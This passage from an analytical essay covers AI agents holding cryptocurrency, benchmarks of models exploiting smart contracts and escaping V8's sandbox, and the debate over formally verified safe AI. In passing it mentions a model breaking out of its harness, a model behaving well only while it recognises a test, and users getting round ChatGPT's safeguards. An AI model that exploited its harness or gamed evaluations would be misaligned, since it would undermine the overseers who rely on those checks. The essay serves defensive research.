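In *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts*, Marino and Juels (2026) argue that agents with cryptocurrency could cause new kinds of harm. One of their reasons is that blockchain accounts "can never be frozen" and that nobody can halt or reverse a transaction. The thefts on Sui and Flow show that this claim is too strong. Sui's validators froze most of the money stolen from Cetus, and Flow's validators halted the whole network. Marino and Juels are right about money that leaves the chain before validators act, such as the part the Cetus attacker had already moved to Ethereum.

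Many of an agent's actions are harder to reverse than a theft on Sui. Nobody can take back a password that an agent has sent to a stranger, though a developer can restore a deleted file from a backup and a bank can sometimes recall a payment. Agents also lack the protection of transactions, which undo a contract's earlier steps if a later one fails. If an agent sends an e-mail and then fails at the next step, the recipient still has the e-mail. TACIT and LACUNA check a program before it runs, which prevents some of these half-finished jobs, but a program that passes can still fail partway if, for example, a website stops responding.

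Some agents already hold cryptocurrency. Marino and Juels describe AgentKit, a set of tools from the exchange Coinbase that lets an agent create a wallet, transfer tokens and publish its own contracts. A mistake in either the agent's harness or the contract could lose the money. Marino and Juels recommend testing agents' ability to use blockchains before release and building kill switches into contracts. But a kill switch is a permission, so the contract would have to control it better than Pawtato controlled its administrator capability.

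### Public contracts and private harnesses

Anyone can download a contract's code and see how much money it holds. This helps attackers, but it also helped outside researchers work out from the bytecode what had gone wrong at both Curve and Pawtato. Bounties like the one CertiK received give outsiders a reason to report a flaw instead of exploiting it.

TACIT is open source, but a company can keep its harness private. Outsiders are then less likely to find a flaw, and they may never hear about an incident, because a data leak does not appear on a public ledger. Secrecy may not stop attackers for long. Of the 541 attacks in CyberChainBench, 116 were on contracts whose source code was not public. Anthropic's Xiao, Killian and colleagues expect AI agents to examine more private software as they get better at reverse-engineering compiled programs.

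### AI agents that find flaws in contracts

A contract language has to withstand human attackers. A harness may also have to withstand the model it restricts, if someone misleads the model or the model pursues goals of its own. It therefore matters how good models are at finding and exploiting flaws.

In December 2025, Xiao and colleagues introduced SCONE-bench, a collection of 405 contracts that real attackers had exploited. They gave ten models copies of the contracts on simulated blockchains. Together, the models exploited 207 and took $550.1 million in simulated money. Some of those attacks may have been in the models' training data, so the researchers looked separately at contracts exploited after that data ended. Three models together exploited about 56% of these.

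The researchers then tested two of the models on 2,849 recent contracts with no known flaws. Both models found two new flaws, worth $3,694 in total. In one contract, the developers had forgotten to mark a function for estimating rewards as read-only, so each call increased the caller's balance. In the other, anyone could name themselves as the recipient of certain fees. A real attacker found the second flaw independently four days later and took about $1,000. Running GPT-5 on all the contracts cost $3,476, so its profit would have been small.

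Results improved quickly after that. OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) reports a test based on 117 flaws from past audits. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 71.0% at exploiting them, compared with 33.3% for GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about six months earlier. Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, May 2026) reports results on an updated SCONE-bench with 12 attacks from after the models' training data ended. Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on all 12, taking $35 million in simulated money. Dollar totals can exaggerate differences between models, because a few contracts hold most of the money. In the 2025 test, two contracts accounted for 92% of the total from recent attacks.

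OpenZeppelin (2026) found that at least four of EVMbench's "high severity" flaws could not be exploited in practice, and *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (2026) found that agents' results at detecting flaws were unstable. These findings make EVMbench's exact scores less reliable, but they do not account for the results on SCONE-bench, where a model gets credit only if its attack makes money in the simulation.

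Fixing a flaw in a contract seems to be harder for AI agents than exploiting it. The best overall agent in Huang and colleagues' tests, which used GPT-5.5, scored 43.7% at exploiting flaws, 37.5% at detecting them and 23.4% at patching them. A patch had to stop the original attack while allowing ordinary transactions. Gemini 3.1 Pro's patches stopped the attack in 98.9% of cases, but they stopped it and allowed all the legitimate transactions in only 1.1%. Similarly, a harness that blocked every action would be secure, but it would also stop the agent from doing its work.

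*AI Smart Contract Audit* (Mansouri, November 2026) compared AI agents using newer models with eight complete audits that Dedaub had carried out before it used AI. Together, the agents found 32 of the 61 serious bugs in the human reports. They did better on the most severe, catching six of the eight critical bugs but only 15 of the 39 medium ones. They also found 16 serious bugs that the auditors had missed. Dedaub sells audits, so it has an interest in showing that auditors are still needed, but it published results that count against its own past work.

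Only one of the eight audits covered a contract in Move. Agents found nine of its 28 serious bugs, up from three in June. The other benchmarks use Ethereum-style contracts, so there is little evidence on how much a restricted language slows AI attackers. Mansouri suspects that the newer models have seen more Move in training. If so, an unfamiliar language will lose some of its protective effect as models learn it.

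None of these tests requires an agent to break out of its own harness. ExploitBench, which Cheng and colleagues also used, comes closer. It covers 41 flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript and WebAssembly in Chrome. V8 has a sandbox meant to contain the damage from such flaws. Mythos Preview gained the ability to run any code it chose in V8's process for 21 of the 41 flaws. The model had an unrepaired copy of V8 and the patch for each flaw, so it did not have to find the flaws itself. The result still matters for harnesses that let agents write WebAssembly or similar programs, because an agent may be able to exploit a known flaw the operator has not yet repaired.

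A smaller language gives an agent fewer ways to act on the information it has. The payments assistant might have information about a flaw in its harness and still be unable to exploit it with `PAY` or `BALANCE`. Its best chance would be the free text of an `ASK` question, if the harness handled that text unsafely.

### The case for formal guarantees

The cases so far concern guarantees about software. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, want guarantees about what an AI system does to the outside world. Their approach has three parts:

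- A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings.
- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces a proof, or a limit on the probability of harm, that other people can check.

Dalrymple and colleagues mainly argue that tests cannot rule out failures nobody has thought of. OpenAI tested ChatGPT for months, and users got round its safeguards within a day of its release. Tests also assume that the system will later face conditions similar to those tested, which may be false if an attacker is choosing the inputs. A system might also recognise a test and behave well only while it lasts. The researchers compare this with early bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but once engineers understood the theory better, the rate fell below 0.4% per decade.

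Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that a proof applies to symbols, not the world. Engineers used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but only to show that it lacked certain kinds of internal bugs. By one analysis, software accounts for about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions, so perfect software would still leave about 80% of the risk.

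Dickson considers most serious AI threats too complicated to model. One proposal was a DNA-making machine that comes with a proof of safety. Dickson argues that predicting what a new virus would do would require simulating a human body for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell. Researchers would also need far more detailed measurements of the body than they have. Even with a valid proof, a buyer could not easily confirm that their machine was the one described in the proof. Curve's users had a similar problem, because the bytecode that held their money did not do what the source code specified.

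Dickson also says that supporters of the approach mostly want proofs of zero risk, not estimates. That is unfair to Dalrymple and colleagues, whose definition explicitly includes limits on probability. One reader similarly complained that Dickson had attacked a more ambitious proposal than the real one. Proving that a machine cannot make certain listed pathogens does not require simulating the human body. But such a machine would protect people only from the pathogens on the list, so the proof's value would still depend on the specification.

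Steve Omohundro, whose work with Max Tegmark was another of Dickson's targets, replied in the comments on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. He agreed with many of the specific points but argued that engineers can design systems that are easy to verify and don't have to verify every possible system. Clarity's designers made the same choice when they gave up recursion and unbounded loops. Omohundro also proposed that an untrusted AI could submit a design or an action with a proof that it is safe, and a simple trusted program would check the proof. Experts had told him to expect AI to prove theorems at the level of a human PhD by 2026, and AI can now write many such proofs.

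Another commenter accepted that programmers could prove a lot about their own software's behavior, but doubted that they could prove it harmless to everything else. A program might send a series of normal requests that triggers an unknown bug in somebody's database. To rule this out, the proof would have to cover every system the program might contact. Runtime Verification faced a small version of this problem when it had to list requirements for the tokens that Dexter 2 trades.

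Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used testing library, makes a similar point about world models in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. Someone still has to show that the model matches reality, so the method moves the problem instead of solving it. Hatfield-Dodds also says the models themselves are far too large for current verification tools, but broadly supports using AI to write verified software. Young goes further in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, arguing that the limits on specifying correct behaviour are theoretical as well as practical. Young reports a proof that even simplified forms of a system verifying its own meaning are NP-complete, so no known method solves every case quickly. This does not refute Omohundro's argument, because a designer can often avoid the hard cases.

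The two sides agree more about software. Dickson also expects verification to be useful for the programs that run power plants and water systems. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) argues that proofs cannot remove every risk, but that proving only the properties people can define would still leave an AI agent fewer ways to exploit a system. It adds that AI could make such proofs cheap enough for ordinary infrastructure.

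Safeguarded AI, the programme Dalrymple directs at the British government research agency ARIA, has moved in this direction. In an interview with ARIA (2025), Dalrymple described widening the programme's tools from controlling physical systems to verifying software, hardware and groups of agents. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the programme has concentrated on these tools and on cybersecurity since May 2026 because of the rapid progress of AI. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI Programme Thesis v2* says the tools should let "fleets of AI agents" produce formally verified software and other work much faster.

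This would make the remaining parts of the trusted base easier to prove correct. A verified compiler would have prevented the Curve thefts, and a proof about the code of Move's verifier, not just a model of it, could have exposed the missing edge. Easier proofs would have helped Dexter less, because it already had a valid proof.
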